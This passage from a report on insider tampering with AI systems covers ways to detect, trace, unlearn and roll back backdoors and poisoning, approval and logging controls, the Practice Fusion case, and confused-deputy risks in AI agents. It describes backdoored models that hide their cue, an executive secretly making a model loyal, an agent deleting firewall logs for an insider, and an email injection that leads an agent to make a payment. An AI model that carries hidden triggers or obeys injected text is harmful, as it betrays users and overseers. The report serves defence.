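They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so they reflected the subject of the training data rather than a backdoor. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on kidney patients' letters should expect kidney words near the top of the list. Petrowitsch and colleagues say that every method they tested failed on at least one backdoor.

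Auditors can also compare the two versions' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that each version gives to possible next words in unrelated text. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests, the whale model almost never mentioned whales without its cue, but the probability of whale-related words had risen enough for this method to rank them first. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues found that a language model asked to describe how two versions differ did about as well as a method that used activations.

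### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Once testers find bad behaviour, they may be able to work out which training examples caused it. An influence score estimates how much the model's error on a trusted example would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used these scores to find poisoned examples in training data for document-summarising models. They then checked the most influential examples for problems such as a summary that contradicted its source. Across nine models and six datasets, 85 to 92 per cent of the examples they flagged were poisoned.

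This result is promising for hospitals, which often use language models to summarise. But the poison made up at least 2.5 per cent of the data and needed no cue. A backdoor would probably be harder to trace. In the simple loan model described earlier, for example, the planted records would have no influence on any trusted application without the cue. Banerjee and Aarne think poison is easier to find when the investigator knows what bad behaviour to look for, but they still list this as an open problem. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) proposes tracing a bad answer to particular phrases as well as whole documents, which would give a reviewer less to read.

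### Monitoring outcomes

All these methods examine the model, but an institution can also examine what happens to the people its decisions affect. The evidence for this approach comes more from real cases than from experiments. At Two Sigma, for example, staff noticed that the researcher's models had become unusually similar to others.

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 4 per cent of one broker's clients will default, but the true rate is 8 per cent. Among 50 loans, the bank would expect two defaults and see about four. Four or more would occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time, so about 14 out of 100 honest brokers with 50 loans each would look equally bad. Among 500 loans, the bank would expect 20 defaults and see about 40. Chance alone would produce 40 or more less than once in 10,000 times. Outcome monitoring therefore works best against tampering that affects many decisions.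 Even then, a bank might wait years for the defaults to occur.

Checking the model against loan defaults also misses people whom the model wrongly rejected, because someone who never got a loan can't default on it. The bank could ask staff to reassess a random sample of rejections without seeing the model's result.

Patients' illnesses make hospital outcomes harder to interpret, as with the death rate on the Houston liver list. A hospital may learn more from measures tied more directly to the model's answers, such as how often clinicians override a suggested dose or how often the model names one company's product first.

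### What a vendor's customer can check

Institutions can monitor outcomes even when they don't own the model, because they keep their own records of what happened. The table shows how much the other methods depend on access to the model.

| Method | Model on the institution's own server | Model on a vendor's server |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Possible | Possible, within the vendor's terms and usage limits |
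| Inspection of internal activity | Possible with specialist help | Only the vendor can normally do it |
| Comparison with an earlier version | Parameters and answers | Usually answers only, while the vendor still offers the old version |
| Tracing to training examples | The institution's own fine-tuning examples | The institution can read its own examples but usually can't calculate their influence |
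| Outcome monitoring | Possible | Possible |

Saint-Luc could use every method in the table if it had the expertise. Duke could not run Microsoft's scanner on the GPT models behind Scout, because the scanner needs the model files. A customer in Duke's position could ask for the vendor's test results, notice before each model change, and time to compare the new version with the old.

Thota and Nilizadeh also developed a check that needs only a model's answers. They made small changes to documents without altering their meaning, and found that poisoned summarising models were two to three times as sensitive to the changes as clean ones. The check separated the two groups perfectly in their tests, but it may not work on a model that behaves normally until it receives a cue. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using the models to check each other's work. A hospital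 could do this for a sample of answers, although two models that draw on the same false guideline may well give the same wrong answer.

### Restoring an earlier version

An institution that kept earlier versions can restore a prompt or guideline within minutes, and a parameter file in the time it takes to copy the file. Storage costs are manageable. Twelve versions of a model the size of Saint-Luc's would need about 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one server.

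Choosing which version to restore can be difficult. If an insider changed a guideline in March and again in June, restoring the May version will leave the March error in place. Staff should restore a version that someone has checked against an independent source, and use its hash to confirm they are loading the right file. They should also keep a copy of the tampered version, because investigators will need it to work out its effects.

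If the poison entered during fine-tuning, the owner can go back to the model saved before that stage and repeat the fine-tuning with clean examples. This may take little work for a hospital with a small model and a few thousand examples. If the poison entered during the first and largest stage of training, the developer may have to repeat the most expensive part of building the model.

Retraining helps only if the owner removes enough of the poisoned data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which 1 per cent of the training data was bad, and retraining without 80 per cent of the bad examples did not remove the harm. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, 100 bad ones would remain, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the data. If the owner suspects one contractor, removing everything that person supplied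 would be safer.

### Removing behaviour without retraining

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen examples from a finished model. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step:

new parameter = old parameter + learning rate × gradient

Ordinary training subtracts the last term to make the model more likely to give the answer in the example, so adding it makes that answer less likely. This doesn't exactly undo the original training, because the gradient now comes from the finished model, whose parameters have changed since it was first trained on the example.

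The evidence on unlearning is mixed. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that existing methods were not "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining. Thota and Nilizadeh had better results with gradient ascent, which recovered 85 per cent of their models' original behaviour on average, at a sixth to a quarter of the cost of retraining. Their poison changed the models' summaries in general, so the damage was easy to measure, and they had already identified many of the bad examples. *MUBox* (2025), which tested image classifiers, found that success varied greatly with the type of poison. A hospital could use unlearning as a stopgap for a known fault, but shouldn't treat it as proof that a backdoor is gone.

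Further training on clean data is no more dependable. No amount of it would remove the backdoor from the simple loan model, although it can weaken one in a language model. Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it switch languages, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Diluting the poison before fine-tuning is also unreliable, since *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a poisoned set can strengthen the poison's effect.

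Safety training may not help either. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's experiments. Haselhorst and colleagues cite evidence that training a model against bad behaviour can teach it to better hide the cue that triggers that behaviour.

Another approach is to delete parts of the model in the hope of removing the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads (the components that relate different parts of a text), the success rate of backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests fell from 21 per cent to about 10 per cent. But the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter, and backdoors that made answers negative sometimes became more effective after heavy deletion. *LLM Forensics* (2026) helps explain why targeted deletion is difficult: the internal features that detect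 a cue do not necessarily control the response to it.

After any repair, testers should try the known cue, partial versions of it and similar phrases. They should also test the behaviour the tampering changed, because the model's accuracy score was normal even before the repair.

### Reviewing past decisions

Repairing a model does not correct the answers it has already given. A false dose may still be in a patient's chart, and a customer the model wrongly rejected may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts security flaws for nine months before anyone notices. Its users can't tell which code is safe, so they have to replace nearly everything written in that time. A hospital or bank with poor records would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

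Recording which documents a model uses for each answer can make a review much smaller. Saint-Luc's assistant handled about 3,900 conversations every six weeks. Suppose someone had altered a guideline and the error had lasted six weeks. Without these records, staff might have to review all 3,900 conversations, which would take 650 hours at ten minutes each. If the records showed that 1 per cent of the answers drew on that guideline, staff could review only those and finish in under seven hours. They would then contact the clinicians who received those answers and check what happened to the patients.

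When the model was at fault, staff can run saved inputs through a clean version and compare the results. A bank can recalculate every past credit score and focus on applications whose outcome would change. A hospital would have to compare doses, diagnoses and recommendations, as it would in regression testing. Both need to have saved the original inputs, because a chart or credit file may have changed since.

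The review can go back only as far as the records do. If nobody can date the tampering, the review has to start from the last version the institution can show was clean. An institution that deletes its logs after 90 days may know that a model was faulty for a year but be unable to identify most of the people affected. An institution that uses a vendor's model also needs to record the exact version that produced each answer, since the vendor may change the model without changing its name.

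Developers have the harder task of establishing when a model went wrong during training. Banerjee and Aarne would like them to keep a snapshot at every training step, but acknowledge that storage would be a major obstacle. For a model the size of Saint-Luc's, 100,000 snapshots of the parameters alone would fill 47 petabytes. A developer that keeps a snapshot every 1,000 steps can trace the start of a fault only to within 1,000 steps.

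The review should also cover any later model trained on the tampered model's answers. For instance, if a hospital used a tampered assistant's discharge summaries as fine-tuning examples, it needs to find and remove those summaries before training the replacement.

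## Approval, separation of duties and audit logs

Stopping a harmful change usually takes much less work than finding everyone it affected. To stop such changes, banks and IT departments have long relied on least privilege, separation of duties, dual approval, tamper-resistant logs and change management. These controls work best when a second person can easily tell a good change from a bad one. A bank employee can check a payment against an invoice, but reviewers have no comparable document for checking a model's parameters.

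### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving people and programs only the access they need to do their task. A bank teller, for example, can accept a deposit but can't change the interest rate on the account.

This rule applies fully to prompts and parameters because few people need to change them. The server that runs the model only has to read the parameter file, and researchers can experiment on a copy.

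Least privilege does much less to protect patients' records than training data, because clinicians have to write records as part of their job. A hospital can limit clinicians' write access, such as by stopping them from editing a colleague's notes, but can't remove it. Engineers only need to edit training examples while they prepare a dataset, so the hospital can make the files read-only once the dataset is approved.

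Banerjee and Aarne apply the same idea to knowledge. They suggest that laboratories give different teams different parts of the system that filters training data, so that no ordinary insider understands all of it. They acknowledge that this slows work and may produce worse filters, and that it concentrates knowledge in a few researchers, who would then be the obvious people to bribe.

### Separation of duties

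Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. In an accounts department, one employee adds suppliers to the payment system and another pays them, so neither can pay an invented supplier without the other's help.

The person who writes a prompt should not also publish it, and a model's developer should not choose the tests that decide whether it goes live. Separating duties is harder with training data, because tasks that look separate may depend on the same person. Suppose a contractor labels 10,000 scans, and the hospital sets aside 1,000 of them at random to test a model trained on the rest. Even if someone else runs the test, it compares the model's output with the contractor's labels. If the contractor mislabelled every scan showing one type of implant, the model will learn the error and the test will count it as correct.

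Small teams also have too few people to divide the work. A hospital with two AI engineers can't give each of five tasks to a different engineer, but it can ask a pharmacist to keep the test answers and another department to approve releases.

### Dual approval

Under dual approval, a change takes effect only after a second authorised person has approved it. This works well for prompts and guidelines, because the approver can read what changed and check it against a source. The publishing software should enforce the rule by rejecting any version that lacks the second approval.

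An approver has to judge a model's parameters by the model's test results and the record of how it was made. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each release and that someone independently check that the live model matches the approved one. A log should record who approved the release, what testing took place and how the model should behave. They recommend similar authorisation for changes to datasets and data filters.

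A laboratory can enforce the rule with a threshold signature, which might require any two of three approvers to sign with their own keys. A bribed approver then can't release a model alone, and releases can continue while one approver is on holiday.

Two people can approve the code, settings and dataset before training, but they can't approve each of 100,000 training steps. A hospital also can't ask a second clinician to approve every note, but it can reserve dual approval for the few fields that have large effects, such as a transplant patient's donor criteria.

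### Tamper-resistant logs

An ordinary log records who did what and when, but an administrator may be able to edit it afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its hash changes, and so do the hashes of all 500 entries after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate all 501. To guard against this, the software can send the newest hash every hour to a system that the administrator can't change, such as an outside auditor's. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage that allows each entry to be written only once.

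The technique works the same way for AI systems, but the log has to include the content of each change as well as its time and author. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording every filter and alteration, so that investigators can find which step poisoned it.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that the log captured every change. Detailed hospital logs also contain patients' information, so hospitals have a reason to delete them early to protect privacy.

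### Change management

Change management is the process of requesting, assessing, testing, approving and installing a change, with a plan for reversing it. For example, a bank might upgrade its payment software on a Sunday and keep the old version ready in case the upgrade fails.

An AI system's behaviour can change without anyone filing a request, for example when a vendor updates a hosted model, a medical society revises a guideline, or an agent saves a new note in its memory. The institution has to decide which of these events count as changes and rerun its tests after each one that does. The change process must also be the only way to alter the live system, since someone circumvented xAI's review process for Grok's prompt.

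Urgent repairs need a faster route. An institution could let one person restore an approved version or switch the system off, but require two people to introduce anything new. An insider could still restore a version with a known fault, so the software should alert a second person every time someone uses this route.

| Control | Records and reference documents | Prompts | Parameters | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
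| Least privilege | Poorly for records; fully for guidelines | Fully | Fully | With changes: data becomes read-only after approval |
| Separation of duties | With changes: someone other than the author checks the source | Fully | With changes: someone other than the developer chooses the tests | With changes: different people label training and test data |
| Dual approval | Poorly for routine notes; fully for guidelines and critical fields | Fully | With changes: the approver judges test results | With changes: it covers code, settings and data, but not each step |
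| Tamper-resistant logs | Fully, if they keep earlier versions | With changes: they keep the full text | With changes: they keep hashes and test results | With changes: they record every alteration to the data |
| Change management | Poorly for records, which change constantly; fully for guidelines | Fully | With changes: it includes vendors' updates | With changes: it includes new data sources |

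### Why reviewers approve bad changes

American bank regulators call a good model review "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the reviewer needs time, the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get the model changed.

A reviewer without expertise can confirm only that the paperwork is complete. The engineers who processed the Two Sigma researcher's tickets could make the edits he asked for, but nobody required them to work out what the edits did.

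Lack of time has a similar effect. A reviewer who receives 60 requests in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If one request in 5,000 is malicious, that reviewer will see one about every 83 working days. Most people would start to skim. The reviewer would be more likely to catch a malicious request if there were fewer requests, each with a short list of things to check.

A second person's check can easily lose its independence, even when both people are qualified. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The hospital's rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. The second nurse checked only 1 per cent of these independently. For 92.5 per cent, the first nurse shared information that could influence the check.

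These compulsory checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it, perhaps because they paid more attention. The study concerns honest mistakes, but someone trying to get a false dose limit past a reviewer has even more reason to explain the change in advance. The reviewer should therefore work from the original source before reading the editor's explanation.

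### What happened when banks added a reviewer

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined whether review by a second person reduces manipulation, using 10,568 credit ratings that 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks proposed for 3,661 small firms.

All six banks used the same model, which rated firms from 1 (most likely to default) to 8. It combined a firm's accounts and repayment history with the loan officer's answers to seven questions about its management and prospects. The officer could override the rating but had to file a report giving a reason. About 77 per cent of the ratings then went to a credit officer, who could change them. The loan officers knew in advance which ratings would get this review. Their pay or promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while the credit officers' did not.

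Loan officers proposed higher ratings when they expected a review. The difference averaged about 0.2 of a notch, equivalent to raising one client in five by a full notch. The credit officers reversed only about one in eight of these one-notch increases.

The reviewers reversed about one in six overrides, which were easy to see, but their corrections were not significantly related to generous answers to the seven questions. Loan officers who had completed more than 22 ratings relied more on those answers to inflate a rating, while less experienced officers relied more on overrides. Someone who edits prompts could similarly learn which words a reviewer always checks and put biased wording elsewhere.

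Ratings that needed approval ended up more generous on average than those that didn't, though this comparison is rough and doesn't adjust for differences between clients. Loan officers raised the ratings that needed approval by an average of 0.28 of a notch above what the model would have given for neutral answers and no override. Credit officers then lowered them by 0.12, leaving a net increase of 0.16. Loan officers raised the ratings that needed no approval by 0.06.

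Some of the loan officers' increases evidently reflected useful knowledge about the firms. At the two banks with data on defaults, firms whose ratings the loan officers had raised were less likely to default than similar firms. The credit officers' corrections had no measurable relationship with default. This part of the study is based on only 161 defaults.

The comparison between reviewed and unreviewed ratings is also open to doubt, because the banks did not choose ratings for review at random. Five of the six banks reviewed either nearly all their ratings or almost none, so other differences between the banks could explain part of the gap. At the sixth, the gap was about half as large and was not statistically significant after Brown and colleagues controlled for the loan officers' characteristics.

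Other studies of banks give more support to review. Brown and colleagues cite work by Tobias Berg, who found that risk managers' involvement reduced credit risk in mortgage lending. They suggest that small-business lending differs because it leaves more to the loan officer's judgement. They also cite a study by Thomas Mosk in which loan officers manipulated information less after they lost the power to decide, although the managers who took over the decisions had similar goals.

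A bank can also have someone check an employee's work later. Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini (2010) studied a bank that regularly moved loan officers to different borrowers. When officers expected a colleague to take over soon, their reports were more accurate and included more bad news. An officer's career suffered more when a successor uncovered bad news than when the officer had reported it.

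Together, the studies suggest that review works better when the reviewer can check a claim against something other than the proposer's opinion. A reviewer can check a dose limit this way if the hospital has an independent reference. To check a prompt change that asks a model to be "more cautious" with certain applicants, the reviewer would need to run the same applications through both versions and compare the results. Institutions could also apply rotation to guidelines by giving each one a new owner every year or two.

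### The cost in delay

Brown and colleagues did not measure how long the second review took. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many integrity controls slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them, but give no figures.

Evidence from other settings gives some idea of how much time such checks take. In the children's hospital, a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. At Google, where engineers review one another's code, half of all changes completed the whole review process in under four hours, according to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018).

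If a hospital makes 40 prompt and guideline edits a month and each takes half an hour to review, a qualified person would spend 20 hours a month on reviews. The delay may be a bigger problem than the review time. Saint-Luc's assistant handled about 94 conversations a day, so waiting one day for approval to correct a dosing fault would expose about 94 more conversations to it.

Idle computers are the larger expense for a laboratory. If 16,000 processors rent for $2 an hour each, a four-hour wait for approval costs $128,000. Managers under this pressure will look for ways around the approval, so it makes sense to complete the review while the computers are doing other work.

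### When the insider outranks the approver

Dual approval depends on the approver being able to refuse. A junior engineer who receives a request from the chief executive may have the skill and time to judge it but fear losing their job if they refuse.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives at AI laboratories deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review their actions. Executives may also have more to gain. If one company suddenly developed a far more capable model, its chief executive could secretly make the model loyal to them personally, then use it to influence policy and public debate.

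Fraud at Theranos and Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests have been cited as evidence of what concentrated power can lead to. Volkswagen is the closest parallel to a laboratory's leader tampering with a model, because its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test and reduced pollution only then. The other two cases mainly show that executives sometimes deceive investors and regulators. None of the three helps to estimate how often a laboratory's leader would tamper with a model.

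Banerjee and Aarne also point out that junior researchers can be dangerous because they work directly on data, training code and parameters, and their actions attract less attention than an executive's. An executive will usually need help from someone with these technical skills, who could become an accomplice or a witness.

An institution can reduce an executive's power over the approval process by choosing approvers who don't report to the person making the request. It can also remove permanent override rights and notify the board whenever someone uses an emergency override. Notifying the board helps only if its members are willing to challenge the executive, which may be unlikely if the executive chose them.

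### Practice Fusion

At Practice Fusion, an American supplier of electronic health records, the people responsible for approving changes approved a harmful one. The company gave doctors its software for free and made money partly by selling drug companies alerts that doctors saw while treating patients. These alerts followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, describes how the company sold one such alert to an opioid manufacturer. The department later identified the manufacturer as Purdue Pharma. By 2015 doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids and prescribing lower doses. Practice Fusion offered Purdue an alert that would increase prescriptions of its extended-release opioids, which are strong and highly addictive. Its staff estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 extra patients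 and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra revenue. An employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person.

Purdue agreed in March 2016 to pay Practice Fusion $959,700 for an alert shown to doctors, including $144,600 for an analysis of past data. Purdue's marketing staff helped design the alert and asked for it to list extended-release opioids among the treatments. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change despite having no experience of treating pain or prescribing these drugs. The officer had read new federal guidelines that advised doctors to start with short-acting opioids, but the alert did not follow them.

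The alert ran from July 2016 until spring 2019 and appeared about 230 million times, so Purdue paid less than half a cent for each appearance. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. The published figures don't show how many patients received an opioid because of the alert, or how many of those patients were harmed.

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted taking illegal payments from an opioid manufacturer for a sponsored alert. The civil settlement also covered claims about 13 other sponsored alerts, which remain allegations. Purdue, the manufacturer, pleaded guilty in November 2020 to its part in the conspiracy.

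Most change controls would not have stopped Practice Fusion's alert. The staff had permission to edit the software, more than one person worked on the design, and a senior doctor approved it, so even a perfect log would have shown an authorised change. Hospitals and clinics that buy AI systems face the same risk from a vendor whose managers accept money to favour a product, and a language model could favour that product less visibly than a menu that lists the drugs.

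### Whistleblowers and outside inspectors

Several people had raised concerns about the Practice Fusion project. In April 2014 a colleague warned a salesman that there were legal implications if a sponsor's money influenced clinical decisions. In September 2015 that colleague passed the new sales materials to another employee, who was told that the proposal had become commercial and contained errors. In December 2016 a Purdue lawyer considered pausing the alert because it had not had a proper legal review. The documents Practice Fusion then sent for the review didn't explain the commercial purpose, and the alert ran for over two more years.

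According to its agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company did not report its own conduct to the government, even after prosecutors formally demanded documents about Purdue. A former sales executive later pleaded guilty to trying to obstruct the investigation, and the HHS Office of Inspector General reported his sentence in *Pennsylvania Man Sentenced To Probation And $20,000 Fine* (2024).

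Employees therefore need a way to report outside their own management. In the United States, the False Claims Act gives some of them a financial reason to do so. A person who exposes fraud against a government programme such as Medicare can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects certain laboratory employees who report catastrophic risks. It requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to share those reports with directors and officers, except any who are accused in them. But it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reports that a model favours one company's drugs might not be protected.

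Whistleblowing also depends on someone other than the insider knowing about the change. Logs that several departments can read make this more likely.

An outside inspector can look for problems that no employee has reported, but needs enough access to do so. The settlement required Practice Fusion to hire an independent organisation to approve every sponsored alert before release. That organisation resigned. Prosecutors claimed that Practice Fusion had denied the organisation adequate access to information and witnesses, left some of its expenses unpaid and failed to replace it (US Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*). Practice Fusion denied breaking the agreement, but in March 2022 it agreed to pay $200,000 and accept 11 more weeks of supervision.

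Prosecutors also alleged that Practice Fusion got its software certified by hiding from the certifier that features were missing. If so, the certifier relied too heavily on what the company told it. An inspector of an AI system should run the live model and read the logs directly, under a contract that the executives can't cancel alone. The inspector also needs to understand AI. Smith and Ingram warn that traditional security assessments often overlook its particular risks.

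### What current rules require

All five controls appear in Special Publication 800-53, the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must apply a standard selection from it, and many companies follow it voluntarily. Dual authorisation is optional, even for the most sensitive systems. When an organisation uses it for system changes, NIST expects both people to be able to judge whether a change correctly carries out what the organisation approved. They could judge this correctly and still install a harmful change if the organisation was wrong to approve it.

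NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general. In August 2025 it proposed a set of overlays, which adapt the controls to particular uses of AI. The proposed subjects include generative AI, fine-tuned predictive models, AI agents and the work of AI developers.

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary joint guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends that organisations track where their data came from, keep a signed change log that nobody can rewrite, and have each person who revises a dataset sign the revision. These records would help investigators trace a poisoned example to an account, but a signature can't show whether the label on a scan is right.

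In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance to banks on model risk. The new version recommends testing a model before its first use, monitoring it afterwards and managing conflicts of interest between developers and the people who check their work. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank simply for not following it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

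The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applications but not a language model that summarises them for a loan officer. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for systems outside the guidance. KPMG (2026) reported that the regulators planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative ones.

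The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to control access to patients' electronic information, record activity in systems that use it and protect it from improper alteration. A false dose in a general guideline may affect every patient who takes the drug, but it doesn't alter any patient's information, so the requirement to prevent improper alteration doesn't clearly apply.

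Medical devices face stricter rules. A manufacturer generally needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission before making a significant change to an AI device, unless the agency has already approved a plan for that type of change. Makers of internet-connected devices must also show reasonable protection against cyberattacks. But software that advises clinicians can fall outside the legal definition of a device if it lets them review the basis for its advice. That review would not expose an altered guideline, as with the pharmacist's false dose limit.

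AI laboratories have more freedom to set their own standards. According to Delaney and colleagues, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, and to follow their own plans. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring signatories to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues recommend that laboratories send regulators the details confidentially, because a public description could help an insider.

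OpenAI's safety framework calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious people inside and outside the company. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that access to its model weights would require authorisation from two people. However, its February 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, the security standard that includes this measure. Two-person authorisation for access to weights mainly protects against theft, and would not stop an authorised employee from adding false examples to a dataset.

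### Whether the law covers authorised staff

Prosecutors have so far relied mostly on older offences in cases like these. They charged the Houston surgeon with making false statements and the Two Sigma researcher with fraud, and Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks. An insider who quietly alters a model out of spite, without lying to anyone or taking money, is harder to charge with offences like these.

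The obvious alternative in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Banerjee and Aarne write that, as far as they know, its use against authorised employees who subvert a model through their normal access is "legally untested". They consider the law clearer when a foreign government is involved, because prosecutors can use the Economic Espionage Act, which covers altering a trade secret without permission as well as stealing one.

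The US Supreme Court narrowed part of the federal computer-misuse law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing information a person is entitled to see. Someone bribed to edit an AI system's prompts could make a similar argument if they had a valid login.

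Another part of the same law forbids intentionally causing damage without authorisation, and it defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data or a program. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had violated this provision by deleting files and disabling backups before he resigned. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the court found that he had no permission to do this kind of damage. The penalties are heavier if the offence could affect a patient's treatment, so the law is better suited to prosecuting someone who falsifies a dose limit than someone who slants a loan summary.

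Changing a sentence in a system prompt may look like ordinary work, whereas deleting backups is plainly harmful. Prosecutors would have to prove that an employee who changed a prompt meant to cause damage and had no permission to make the change. Their case would be much stronger if the employer had a written rule requiring a second person's approval and a log showing that the employee had evaded that rule.

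## Applying staff controls to AI agents

Limits on what staff can change do little if an employee can ask a program with wider access to make the change. An AI agent, a model that can take actions in other systems, such as editing records or running code, may be such a program. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a company agent that can open source code across the whole organisation. Developers can use it to get files they have no permission to open themselves.

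### Borrowing an agent's access

Suppose a bank lets loan officers enter applications but not change customers' credit limits. The bank also gives them an agent with its own login, which can change any limit. An officer asks the agent to correct a friend's limit from €5,000 to €15,000. The account database accepts the change because it comes from the agent's login, and only the agent appears in the log.

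Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide authority uses it for someone who lacks it. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy*, by Norm Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates code) that let customers choose where to save a report. The compiler also had permission to write statistics in its own directory, where Tymshare kept its billing records. When a customer gave the name of the billing file, the compiler wrote the report over it. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company but no way to keep the two separate.

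The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example of a malicious insider misusing an agent that installs security updates and can write anywhere on the company's devices. The insider, an employee outside the IT department, asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both.

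The bank could instruct its agent to refuse such requests, but whether it refuses may depend on how the officer words them. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models are "inherently confusable" because they have no firm boundary between instructions and other text. He recommends ordinary software safeguards that limit what the system can do. In the bank, the account database should therefore check who is asking.

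### Passing on the employee's permissions

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the failure precisely: the agent has permission to use a resource, the person who made the request does not, and the agent uses it anyway. The database can prevent this with a simple rule:

allow the action only if the employee may do it and the agent may do it

The officer's request would then fail, because the officer can't change credit limits. Saint-Luc's assistant already works this way when it reads charts, since its access token limits it to what the clinician may see. An agent that edits charts would also need to be limited to the edits the clinician may make.

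A request must also show which agent is acting for which employee. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, contrasts impersonation with delegation. An agent that impersonates an employee uses the employee's own token, so their actions look the same in the log. With delegation, the token names both the agent and the employee.

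Many existing login systems don't suit AI agents well. *AI Identity* (2026) traces the difficulty to standards such as OAuth, which lets one program act for a user in another. OAuth assumes that the user is present to give consent and that authority passes to only one program, but an agent may work overnight and hand parts of its task to other agents. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged either let the agent impersonate the user or give it a permanent key with broad access.

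Limits on permissions can also get lost between agents. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent pays because its own login is valid. South describes tokens that each agent can narrow before handing them on. With these, the finance agent would have received permission only to read. But no standard format exists for recording a chain of delegation, which *AI Identity* lists as an obstacle to companies adopting agents.

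Even a perfect chain won't stop a pharmacist from misusing existing permission to edit dosing guidelines, and it doesn't cover text that someone else wrote. If a records clerk files a letter containing hidden instructions, a doctor's agent may follow them with the doctor's permissions. David C favours a rule that drops an agent's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. An agent reading outside letters then couldn't prescribe anything, and a clinician would have to submit any order it drafted. This takes some time, but it keeps the clerk from gaining a doctor's permissions.

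Staff controls are even harder to apply to agents that serve a whole team. If 20 people can read an agent's answers in a shared channel, the answers should draw only on data that all 20 are allowed to see. South found no widely used protocol for agents shared this way.

### The proposal to treat agents as insiders

In his essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (10 October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes treating AI models themselves "like insider risks", because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants companies to give models identities, limit their privileges, log their actions and be able to stop them mid-task, using controls outside the model that it can't alter.

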